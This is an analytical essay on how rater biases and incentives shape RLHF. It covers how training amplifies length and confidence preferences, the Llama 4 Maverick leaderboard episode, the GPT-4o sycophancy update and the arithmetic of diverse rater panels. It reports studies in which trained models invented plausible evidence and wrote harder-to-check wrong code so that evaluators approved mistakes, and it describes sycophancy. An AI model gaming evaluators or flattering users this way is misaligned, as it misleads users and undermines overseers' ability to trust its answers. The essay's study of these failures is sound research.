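Hosking and colleagues paid their raters a fixed fee for each pair of answers. Spending five more minutes on each pair to look up facts would have cut a rater's pay from about £13 an hour to about £4.60. Tone is apparent from the first sentence, so a rater who wants to earn a reasonable wage has good reason to rely on it.

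*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) tested how the cost of learning an adviser's accuracy changes the effect of the adviser's confidence. In the second study, 377 people, mostly students at an American university, estimated strangers' weights from five photographs. For each photograph, an adviser suggested a weight range and stated high or low confidence in it. Accurate estimates earned up to two tickets in a prize draw. Some participants learned after each photograph how accurate the adviser had been, some never learned, and some could buy this information for one ticket.

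The table shows how far participants moved their estimates towards the advice, where 0 means not at all and 1 means all the way.

| Information about the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Costs one ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Unavailable | 0.93 | 0.60 |

When information about the advisers' accuracy was free, people mainly followed whichever adviser had been accurate, and any preference for the confident one was small enough to be chance. When that information was unavailable, they followed the confident adviser much more closely than the other, and accuracy made no difference. Raters who never find out whether the answer they chose was right are in much the same position.

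Confidence also discouraged people from checking. Over the five photographs, participants bought information an average of 1.58 times from an unconfident adviser and 0.63 times from a confident one. Sah and colleagues charged half of the maximum reward for the information and gave it only after a participant's final estimate for that photograph, so it could help only with later ones. Some people may reasonably have decided that it was not worth buying, but that does not explain why they bought less of it when the adviser sounded sure.

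The effort of checking facts explains why raters miss errors, but not why they miss more of them in confident answers. If raters skipped the facts and chose at random, their ratings would be noisy but would not favour either tone. The bias arises when raters have both a reason not to check and a cue to use instead. The explanations therefore combine, and the one that matters most may depend on the task. In *PRIMEAPE*, for example, the unhurried annotators did not treat length as a sign of truth in four of the seven languages.

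Giving raters more time and paying them for accuracy will probably not remove every bias. Ye and colleagues cite evidence that the illusory truth effect persists when people have an incentive to be accurate, and in their own analysis the effect did not reliably depend on how long people had for the final judgment. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, paying people for accuracy only partly protected them from wrong AI advice.

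### Can people unlearn these habits?

In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Unkelbach (2007) proposed that people learn from experience that fluent statements tend to be true. If so, different experience should teach them the opposite. In one experiment, Unkelbach trained participants on true statements shown in low-contrast colours and false statements shown in high-contrast colours. Participants then rated repeated statements as less likely to be true than new ones, which reversed the usual effect.

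Unkelbach and Stahl's *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect* separates two steps that help explain this result. Repetition automatically makes a statement easier to process, but what people conclude from that ease can change.

But the new lesson may not carry over to other cues. Vogel and colleagues describe a later experiment by Silva and others that used the same kind of training, then varied contrast and repetition together. The trained participants distrusted high contrast but still judged repeated statements to be truer. Similarly, a rater who learns to distrust emphatic wording might still trust length.

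Being told that a source is unreliable may not be enough either. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing*, had 527 people read statements about products, most of them labelled as advertising for one group and as scientific studies for the other. Later, both groups rated repeated statements as truer than new ones, by about the same amount. In a second experiment, participants judged each statement's truth on first reading, and the effect disappeared. Lin and colleagues found that judging accuracy at the start also removed the effect for false headlines in India and the Philippines and among content moderators. Judging accuracy early therefore seems to help more than having a general reason to distrust the source, although Ye and colleagues note that the protection seems to fade after about two days.

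People can also stop trusting a confident speaker. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that a mistake damages a witness's credibility more if the witness was sure about it. In an experiment described by the British Psychological Society, participants at first believed the more confident of two witnesses to a car accident. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the less confident one more credible. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) suggest this happens because people assume confidence is justified until they get evidence of how well it matches accuracy.

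Raters often can't learn this way. They would have to discover that a confident answer was wrong, which they rarely do without checking it, and they would have to know which model wrote it. When the models are anonymous, a rater who catches an error in one comparison can't trust that model less in the next, although a rater who finds enough errors may become warier of AI answers in general.

### Which biases should appear everywhere?

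The fluency explanation predicts a small average bias in almost every group, because people everywhere find familiar statements easier to process. The results for repetition in India and the Philippines fit this prediction. The prediction is much less certain for well-written prose than for repeated claims, and some individuals could respond in the opposite way without contradicting it.

The confidence heuristic should bias raters in the same direction wherever people who know the answer tend to sound surer, but the size of the bias should vary with local habits of speech. In the earlier illustration, suppose that people who were right sounded sure only 60% of the time, while people who were wrong still sounded sure 40% of the time. A sure tone would then raise the chance of being right to 78%, and a reader who relied on tone would overtrust the always-confident model by 8 points instead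 of 12. If the two figures were reversed, so that people who were wrong sounded sure more often, a sure tone would lower the chance to 61%, and the reader would undertrust the model by 9 points. A researcher looking for raters who resist a confident tone might therefore start with people who have often seen confident speakers proved wrong.

If raters judge by appearances because checking takes time and effort, their biases should differ more between jobs than between countries. Lawyers with two minutes for a long memo may rely on appearances as much as crowdworkers do, and crowdworkers with time and a reason to check may catch more errors. If a company hires raters in Manila and Manchester on the same terms, with a fixed fee per item and no reward for finding a mistake, both groups have the same reason to judge by tone. Their shared bias could then be mistaken for a general feature of human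 psychology, even though much of it came from how they were paid.

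## Does training on ratings teach models to exploit these biases?

A model trained on slightly biased ratings can become much more biased than the raters. Researchers have found that when ratings weakly favor longer answers, training can double the length of a model's answers. In one disputed experiment, training also made wrong answers more convincing to the people who checked them. The risk seems greatest when neither the rater nor the reward model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

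### How a small tilt grows

In the last step of RLHF, the developer usually subtracts a penalty from the reward model's score if the model moves too far from the original one, which helps to keep the answers readable. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the best possible result of this trade-off:

$$\pi_{\text{trained}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{original}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

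Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model writes answer $y$ to a given prompt, $r(y)$ is the reward model's score for that answer, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the original model is equally likely to write a short or a long version of an answer, and the two are equally good. If raters choose the long version 55.7% of the time, the best-fitting gap between their scores is ln(55.7/44.3), or about 0.23. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model would also write the long version 55.7% of the time. But developers often use a much weaker penalty. With $\beta = 0.12$, the model would write the long version 87% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.04$, 99.7% of the time.

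Real training stops short of this optimum, and real answers come in more than two lengths. Still, the example shows that a bias can grow even if the reward model has learned the raters' preferences perfectly. This happens because training pushes the model towards whichever version scores higher, rather than matching how often raters prefer each one.

The same arithmetic would favour correct answers if the reward model scored them higher, and training does sometimes make a model more accurate. But style is usually easier to change, because the formula multiplies the chance that the original model would have written an answer. A gap of 0.23 with $\beta = 0.04$ multiplies the odds by about 300, so a one-in-a-million chance of solving a hard problem would rise to only about 1 in 3,300. Nearly any model, however, can add a paragraph or leave out "I think", and the same change can raise its score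 on thousands of different prompts.

### Length before and after training

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement in reward came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of preferences: WebGPT, in which people compared long answers to questions; Stack, which used upvotes on technical questions from the Stack Exchange websites; and RLCD, in which an AI model generated the better and worse answers.

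The researchers grouped answers by length into 20-token bands and measured how much the reward rose within each band, to separate the effect of length from everything else. They also trained models with a reward that ignored content and rose as an answer approached a target length. AI judges then compared the trained models' answers with the original model's.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
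| Longer answer preferred in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average tokens, before → after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain due to length | 98% | 47% | 73% |
| Win rate over the original, normal reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the original, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The preference for length was weakest in WebGPT, but answers there lengthened the most after training, so the size of a bias in the ratings is a poor guide to its size in the trained model. The Stack answers could lengthen less because they were already close to the maximum length.

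The 98% figure is less certain than it looks, because the trained WebGPT model wrote such long answers that few of the original answers were of similar length. A run with a stronger penalty kept the lengths closer, and length still accounted for about 85% of the gain.

Much of the amplification on WebGPT happened in the reward model, before this last step. Among several answers to the same question, the correlation between length and the reward model's score was 0.72, although raters had chosen the longer answer only slightly more than half the time. Singhal and colleagues found that reward models gave similar scores to both answers in most of the training pairs. Where the scores clearly differed, the longer answer mostly scored higher, including in pairs where raters had preferred the shorter one. A reward model can end up relying on length if the other reasons for raters' choices are harder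 to learn.

Longer answers alone don't explain the success of the length-only reward. On WebGPT, the model trained this way wrote 118 tokens on average and won 56% of comparisons, while choosing the longest of eight answers from the original model gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%. Training on length had therefore changed something else as well, and the researchers suspect that the penalty for moving away from the original model led to more descriptive answers. The win rates are also weaker evidence than human votes would be, because the judges were AI models, which may have their own bias towards length.

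*Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports similar growth in summaries. Raters preferred slightly longer summaries, but after RLHF the summaries were about twice as long. They also copied passages about twice as long from the source text, although raters only slightly preferred copying.

Training can also amplify a feature that raters did not favour. In a dataset of conversations with an AI assistant, about 8% of the preferred answers and 8% of the rejected ones contained lists. After training, roughly half of the model's answers did. This is probably because preference data contain little information about answers unlike the ones people rated. In the same study, 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data but gave conflicting scores to answers less like those in the training data. Most of them made the same error about lists, though, and averaging the scores of five reward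 models did not solve the problem.

### Do people accept more wrong answers after RLHF?

Longer answers and extra lists are easy to notice, but Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF could also make a model's mistakes harder to find. Their early study used two 7-billion-parameter models, one for reading-comprehension questions and one for programming.

In the reading task, the model received a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one learned from people's judgments of similar arguments and the other from Chatbot Arena votes. In the programming task, the model wrote Python programs to solve algorithmic problems. There were too few human judgments to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem. They chose this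 rule because programmers in a pilot study had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own. The rule's correlation with human judgments was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between different people's judgments.

The judges were 35 experienced readers, all native English speakers, and 10 university students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and nobody knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

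| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong judgments, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positives, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models' correctness barely improved. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward model, the readers' judgments were less accurate than random guessing.

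Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more mistakes after RLHF, so a few gullible people could not have produced these results. The evaluators were also still trying, since readers used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence, picked quotations that seemed to support a wrong answer, and argued more consistently. Before training, it had sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which made the mistake easy to catch. The trained programming model made fewer of the obvious errors that people look for first. Its wrong programs were also harder to read, so the students had to rely on their own tests, which the programs often passed while failing the full set.

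In another run, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model only for being correct. It was correct more often, and false positives rose much less. On the reading questions, its explanations were generally unconvincing because the reward didn't encourage good ones, and readers often said they were unsure. Programmers became better at knowing when they were right. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than further training itself, had made the mistakes so persuasive.

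Such answers may also be hard to detect from a model's internal activity. In earlier work, a probe (a small classifier that reads this activity) identified the faulty code of a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly, but a similar probe did little better than chance on the programs in this study. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) cautions that a probe's failure to transfer to a new task doesn't show that the model has no internal signal of the error.

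### How far does the experiment generalise?

An obvious objection is that the raters had too little time. In three minutes, someone reading 250 words a minute could get through only about a fifth of a typical passage, and more time would surely have exposed some of the false arguments. But real raters are often in a hurry too, as were Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers and the lawyers in *JudgmentBench*.

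The models were also small and old by current standards. A more capable model would get more of the questions right, but it might argue better for the answers it got wrong, so it is hard to say whether the effect would be stronger or weaker. The programming result is weaker evidence because its reward came from two easy tests, not from people's ratings. Because the evaluators were native English speakers and students from a few technical subjects, the experiment can't show whether a more varied group would have caught more errors.

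In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) raise a more serious challenge. They examined the code and found that neither reward model for the reading task had access to the passage. Each received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, so it could judge whether the argument sounded good but could not check it against the passage. The model being trained received only the first few hundred tokens of the passage. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o assess these shortened passages, and it judged that 86% to 88% did not contain enough information to answer the questions.

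A model in that position can do little to improve its accuracy, but it can still learn to argue more persuasively. When the critics reran the original set-up, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then gave the full passage to both the reward model and the model being trained, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason step by step. With the reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore also depended on the older model or other details of the set-up.

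According to the critics, Wen and colleagues regard the missing information as part of the design, since real raters can't check everything either. This argument has some merit, but their evaluators had the passage, and a developer would normally give a reward model at least as much information as the raters had. The original paper also presented its training as standard practice without mentioning these restrictions. Its results on the reading task are therefore poor evidence of what ordinary RLHF does to a model that could have found the right answer.

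These results are better evidence of what happens when raters can't check an answer. People accepted more of the wrong answers after training, and the critique does not dispute those judgments. Raters also can't check the answers to many real questions, because the subject is too specialised or the source too long. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* makes this point about invented references. An answer with invented references gets the same rating as one with real references unless someone looks them up, and preference collection usually skips that expensive step.

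Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so the repaired experiment also does not show that the remaining mistakes were harmless. A pessimistic guess is that the share of wrong answers that readers accepted still rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. Before training, 51% of answers would be wrong, and readers would accept a wrong answer about 24% of the time (46.7% of 51%). After training, 28% would be wrong, and readers would accept a wrong answer about 20% of the time (70.2% of 28%). Readers would be misled slightly less often overall, but they would be much worse at spotting mistakes.

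The critics fixed only one of the three set-ups. They think the task-specific reward model has the same problem, since it wasn't given the passages either. The programming results are harder to dismiss, because the model received most of the problems in full. But roughly a third were cut short, and the limit on program length may have encouraged dense code that was hard to read.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in commercial systems, but they attribute it to training on user feedback, which they distinguish from paid raters' judgments.

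### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 models and reported that an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on Chatbot Arena, then called LMArena. The score put it just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the version on the leaderboard was not the one people could download, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reported.

LMArena then released more than 2,000 comparisons involving the model. It said in a statement that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to The Decoder (2025), the model's answers in these comparisons were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The model fell from second place to fifth when LMArena controlled for length and formatting.

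The downloadable version did much worse. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reported that it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been available for months. Controlling for style had lowered the experimental version by only three places, so length and formatting probably explain just part of the gap between the two versions. Tone may explain some of the rest, or the experimental version may have been better at conversation.

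RLHF normally optimises for human preference too, and LMArena's complaint was about disclosure. Without knowing how Meta customised the model, nobody outside the company can say whether it learned to exploit voters' biases or to give answers they would still prefer after checking. Voters would reward both, so their votes alone could not settle the question.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. For a GPT-4o update that it later withdrew, the company added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour more agreeable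 answers.

Before the release, the new model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions, also seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

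OpenAI finished releasing the model to everyone on Friday, April 25, 2025. By Sunday it could see from early use, user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the old version.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, "across every culture and context". Few rater panels could be more varied. If the thumbs data came from a rough cross-section of these users, their differences did not remove the preference for agreement. This would be expected if each user was rating replies to their own messages and rewarding the model for taking their side.

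This large and varied public noticed the problem within days of the full release, whereas only a small number of people had taken part in the A/B test. The failure was in the measure OpenAI relied on. A thumbs-up shows that somebody liked a reply when they read it, and the company admitted that it had focused too much on this kind of short-term feedback. A person may enjoy one flattering answer and only later realise that the model praises everything.

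The case doesn't show how much of the change came from the thumbs data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent information. To isolate the effect of user feedback, the company would have to train the same model with and without it and publish the comparison.

### Do newer reward models still favour confidence?

Some newer reward models penalise length, but they still favour confident wording. *One Bias After Another* tested five reward models for this preference, including one that led a major public ranking, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to right and wrong answers.

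A good reward model should prefer a plain correct answer to a hedged one, since needless doubt doesn't help the reader. It should also prefer a hedged correct answer to any wrong one, and a hedged wrong answer to a plain wrong one. But all five reward models favoured the plain version of wrong answers. Hedging the correct answer also reduced their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

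Training on such scores does not always make a model overconfident, even when the reward model's bias is measurable. Lamparth and colleagues used one of the same reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, to train a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. Ordinary RLHF barely changed the model's expressed confidence or its accuracy. Perhaps the training was too short for the model to pick up the bias, or perhaps the model, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, rarely hedged to begin with.

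The result changed when the researchers subtracted points for length. Answers became shorter, as intended, but the model expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that blocking one way to score highly had pushed the model towards another. Their strongest penalty was 8 points per 100 tokens, so a ten-token hedge would have lost the model 0.8 points, which may be one reason it expressed more confidence.

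Both studies used open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and commercial developers may combine many more training signals, as OpenAI does. How much a leading chatbot learns its raters' preference for confident answers will depend on how much weight the developer gives to their approval, and on whether another signal rewards the model for admitting that it doesn't know.

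## What does a more diverse panel cancel, and what does it leave?

Raters from different groups disagree about values and harm, and a uniform panel hides that disagreement. Raters also make mistakes, and combining many ratings removes most of them if the mistakes are independent. Both are good reasons to want a diverse panel, but neither is a reason to expect it to correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes.

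### The case for diversity

When annotators disagree about an example, developers usually keep the majority's label and train a model on it. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) object in *Jury Learning* that this overrides smaller groups without anyone deciding to do so. On average, more than a third of annotators disagree when an online comment is classified as toxic. A toxicity classifier can score 0.95 out of 1 against majority labels but only 0.73 against the labels of all annotators.

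One alternative is a model that predicts how each annotator would judge a comment, so that a developer can choose whose judgments to combine. Eighteen moderators of online communities used it to assemble juries. Non-White people had 2.9 times as much representation on these juries as on those implied by a large toxicity dataset, and non-binary people had 31.5 times as much. The new juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments. The choice of raters therefore matters, though this result doesn't show that the new verdicts were better.

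Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, make a similar case for judging the safety of chatbots. They recruited 123 Americans, aiming for equal numbers in twelve groups defined by age and ethnicity. Each person rated the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. After removing 19 careless raters, the researchers had 104 ratings of every conversation, while most projects collect three to five. They avoid calling the differences between raters bias, because a model serving a varied population may need to reflect them.

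The advocates are right about questions like these. If people want different things, as the 15,000 people in Zhang and colleagues' survey did, a uniform panel can't reveal what the missing groups want, however careful its raters are. Diversity can also add knowledge, since someone from the group that a slur targets may recognise it when others don't.

### What averaging removes

Errors about quality need a different calculation. Suppose that rater $i$ gives an answer the score

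$$s_i = q + w_i x + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $q$ is the answer's quality and $x$ is its polish, meaning how much it has of some surface feature such as length. The weight $w_i$ is the credit that this rater gives for each unit of polish, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. The average of $n$ raters is

$$\bar{s} = q + \bar{w}x + \bar{\varepsilon}$$

If $n$ raters are drawn at random from one population, the average noise and the distance between $\bar{w}$ and the population's average weight both typically shrink by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, but the population's average weight stays the same.

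In the PRISM ratings, the weight people put on length averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. The average weight for a panel of 100 would therefore be 0.23, give or take 0.017 (0.17/10). A panel of 10,000 would narrow that margin to 0.0017, but the average would still be about 0.23. Some of that weight is taste, but averaging doesn't remove whatever part of it is bias.

A bigger panel is even more likely than a single rater to have the bias. By the earlier estimate, about 9% of individuals do not reward length, but there is about a 0.1% chance that the average of five randomly chosen people does not reward it.

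Adding raters from new groups can change a panel's average bias, while adding more raters from the same groups can't. In an invented example, three groups have average weights of 0.35, 0.23 and 0.11. A developer who switched from hiring only from the first group to hiring equally from all three would cut the panel's average weight from 0.35 to 0.23. A developer who had hired only from the third group would roughly double it, from 0.11 to 0.23. A mixed panel has the average bias of its groups, so it is less biased than a panel drawn only from the most biased group but more biased than one drawn only from the least biased.

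### Page's identity

The political scientist Scott Page uses an equation that makes the role of diversity exact:

$$(c-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(s_i-\theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(s_i-c)^2$$

The true value is $\theta$, the individual estimates are $s_i$, and their average is $c$. The crowd's squared error, $(c-\theta)^2$, equals the average of the individual squared errors, $(s_i-\theta)^2$, minus the diversity of the estimates, which is their average squared distance from $c$. This is true of any set of numbers.

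Page's example is a contest, reported by Francis Galton, to guess the weight of a steer. The average squared error was 2,956.0 and the diversity was 2,955.4, so the crowd's squared error was 0.6. A typical guess was off by about 54 pounds, but the average of all the guesses was off by less than one pound because the overestimates almost exactly offset the underestimates.

Now suppose that a long, confident-sounding answer deserves a 2 out of 5, but three raters give it 4, 4 and 5. Their average rating is 4.33. Its squared error is 5.44, which equals the raters' average squared error of 5.67 minus their diversity (the variance of their ratings) of 0.22, with rounding. All three overrate the answer and differ only in how much, so their diversity removes about 4% of the error.

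Replacing the third rater helps more or less depending on the direction in which the new one errs. The new rater is off by one point in both rows of this table:

| Ratings (true value 2) | Average error | Diversity | Crowd error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 5 | 5.67 | 0.22 | 5.44 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 3.00 | 0.22 | 2.78 |
| 4, 4, 1 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The rater who gives a 3 improves the result only by being more accurate, while the rater who gives a 1 is no more accurate but offsets part of the others' error by erring in the opposite direction. A developer who recruits for diversity hopes to find raters like the one who gives a 1. If 91% of people reward length, most new recruits will resemble the first two raters, whatever country they come from.

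Researchers who combine the predictions of several computer models face the same trade-off. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) extends the analysis to many other measures of error and treats diversity as a third component alongside bias and variance.

### When the majority is wrong

In many rating tasks, raters choose between options instead of giving a number, and the developer takes a majority vote. The classic argument for large panels in such cases is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and voters err independently, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows. If each rater is right 60% of the time, a majority of 25 is right about 85% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%.

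By the same arithmetic, a larger panel is less accurate when each rater is wrong more often than right. If each rater is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of 25 raters is right about 15% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 about 2%. Raters did this badly in one part of Wen and colleagues' experiment, where readers accepted 70% of the trained model's wrong answers. If each of 25 readers had a 70% chance of accepting a particular wrong answer, independently of the others, the majority would accept it more than 98% of the time.

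Raters are not this bad at everything. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a more realistic theorem for people who are usually competent but sometimes face misleading evidence. They write that "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". Suppose that 80% of answers are straightforward and 20% are misleading, and that each rater judges the straightforward ones correctly 70% of the time and the misleading ones 30% of the time. A single rater is then right on 62% of all answers, the majority of a 25-person panel on about 79%, and the majority of a very large panel on 80%.

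The panel is an improvement overall, but its accuracy on the misleading answers has fallen from 30% to under 2%. A model trained on these verdicts can still gain by producing more misleading answers, which the panel will now reward almost every time.

Making raters work alone does not solve this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against assuming that people who don't influence one another err independently. They may still share evidence, a language or a set of concepts, and any of these can lead them to the same mistake. Raters of AI answers share an obvious influence, the confident text they all read.

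### How many independent raters is a panel worth?

Statisticians can express the cost of shared mistakes as an effective number of raters. Suppose that raters' errors all have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and that any two raters' errors have a correlation of $r$. The variance of their average error is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)r\bigr)$$

A panel of independent raters with the same variance would need only

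$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

members. With $r = 0.3$, 100 raters count as 100/30.7, or about 3. A thousand also count as about 3, because the number can never exceed $1/r$.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to AI models and people who had judged how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. Samples of ten human labels counted as 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset, while nine AI judges counted as only 2.2 to 2.5. The human figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16, so 100 such people would count as about 6 to 11.

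Those human figures are probably too favourable for this question. Kohli treated the annotators as interchangeable and took the majority label of 100 people as the right answer. If most people make the same mistake, the calculation counts it as correct.

*In Crowd Veritas* (2025) provides some direct evidence that people's errors cluster on particular statements. Crowdworkers judged the truth of statements that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had already rated, and some statements were consistently among the most misjudged. Workers who answered at random caused many of the errors in the later batches, but the remaining errors seemed to depend on the statement. A developer could remove the random answers by hiring more careful workers, but those workers would still misjudge some statements.

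A panel of AI judges can also be less diverse than its mix of model families suggests. Kohli's nine judges came from seven families, yet the errors of models from different families were almost as strongly correlated (0.39) as those of models from the same family (0.44). Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.56 among leading models from three different companies, so the three judges were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. But adding five small open models to a panel of six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8.

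The mixed panel of eleven was more independent but slightly less accurate. It was right on 91.5% of the comparisons, while the three leading models from different companies were right on 93.3%. People may behave differently from language models, but a similar problem could arise if a company recruits raters in ten countries and nationality has little to do with which errors each rater misses.

The effective number also does not reflect an error that is the same on every answer. Suppose all raters score every answer one point too high, plus independent noise. Their errors are uncorrelated, so 100 raters count as 100, but their average is still one point too high. A developer would have to measure the average error separately, by checking ratings of answers whose quality is known.

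### Would another way of combining the ratings help?

Someone on a panel may have noticed the error, but the aggregation rule, which turns many judgments into one, determines whether the result reflects that person's judgment.

In a hypothetical panel of 25, each rater independently has a 9% chance of catching a particular factual error and a 2% chance of flagging a sound answer by mistake. The 9% is roughly the number of errors Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers marked in assertive answers, divided by the number the researchers found.

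| Rule for rejecting an answer | Wrong answers rejected | Sound answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| At least 13 of 25 raters flag it | almost none | almost none |
| At least 3 flag it | 39% | 1% |
| At least 2 flag it | 67% | 9% |
| At least 1 flags it | 91% | 40% |

The majority rule catches fewer than one in a million such errors, although on average two of the 25 raters notice each one. Averaging the scores works only slightly better. If everyone who notices the error takes off two points, the mean falls by 0.18, and a confident tone could easily raise it by more than that.

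Rejecting every answer with at least one flag catches nine errors in ten, but if a quarter of the answers are wrong, more than half of those rejected will be sound. Requiring two flags gives a better balance here. The right threshold depends on how much harm a false alarm does, and the developer may prefer to send flagged answers to an expert instead of rejecting them.

These results depend heavily on raters catching errors independently. Suppose the average catch rate is still 9%, but now because nine out of ten raters catch the same tenth of the errors and nobody can see the rest. Acting on a single flag then catches only 10% of errors, the same 10% that the majority rule catches, because no rule can recover an error that no panel member notices.

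Different expertise could help more here than different nationality. In *Style Over Substance*, crowdworkers scored short answers with several major factual errors almost as highly as short correct ones, at 955 and 963 on a scale like the one used to rank chess players, which corresponds to preferring the correct answer about 51% of the time. The expert annotators were good at finding factual errors, though not perfect. But if a developer adds one expert to 24 crowdworkers and takes the majority vote, the expert's vote usually won't change the result.

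In the DICES data, experts labelled 30% of the conversations unsafe that the majority of a demographically diverse panel had called safe, and only 4% the other way round. With 104 raters on every conversation, random noise can explain little of this imbalance. The raters were not necessarily wrong, because the experts also write the rating guidelines and may apply a stricter standard. But if the experts noticed real dangers that most people overlook, the panel's diversity did not correct for this.

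A developer can overrule a majority without knowing who the experts are. The developer asks each rater for a verdict and a guess at how the others will vote, then chooses the verdict that is more popular than the raters predicted. If 30% of raters say a claim is false, but the panel on average expected only 15% to say so, the developer chooses "false". This method relies on the raters who spot an error also realising that others will miss it, so it can't help when hardly anyone spots the error.

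No single rule for combining verdicts suits every pattern of mistakes. Hossain and colleagues distinguish errors that most judges share from errors concentrated in a smaller group. When a smaller group is the problem, it helps to trust verdicts with strong support from outside that group. When most judges share the errors, it can help to give less credit to agreement among judges who tend to be wrong together. They therefore propose using a small set of examples with known answers to choose the rule. On eight datasets about factual accuracy, their method chose an ordinary majority vote every time.

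### A veto for every group

A developer who worries about one group's bias could score each answer by its lowest group average, so that an answer must satisfy every group. If a polished answer is 0.2 points worse in quality than a plain one, each of the three earlier groups, with weights of 0.35, 0.23 and 0.11, prefers the polished answer when its weight times the difference in polish is more than 0.2.

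| Group's weight on polish | Net advantage when polish is 1.5 higher | Net advantage when polish is 2 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | +0.325 | +0.50 |
| 0.23 | +0.145 | +0.26 |
| 0.11 | −0.035 | +0.02 |

At a polish of 1.5, the third group blocks the worse answer, which would have won easily on the average score. At 2, the worse answer passes all three groups. The rule raises the amount of polish that an answer needs from about 0.9 to about 1.8, which is an improvement when the set of answers is fixed. But a model in training can keep adding polish as long as that raises its reward, and it will pass this threshold if it can add enough.

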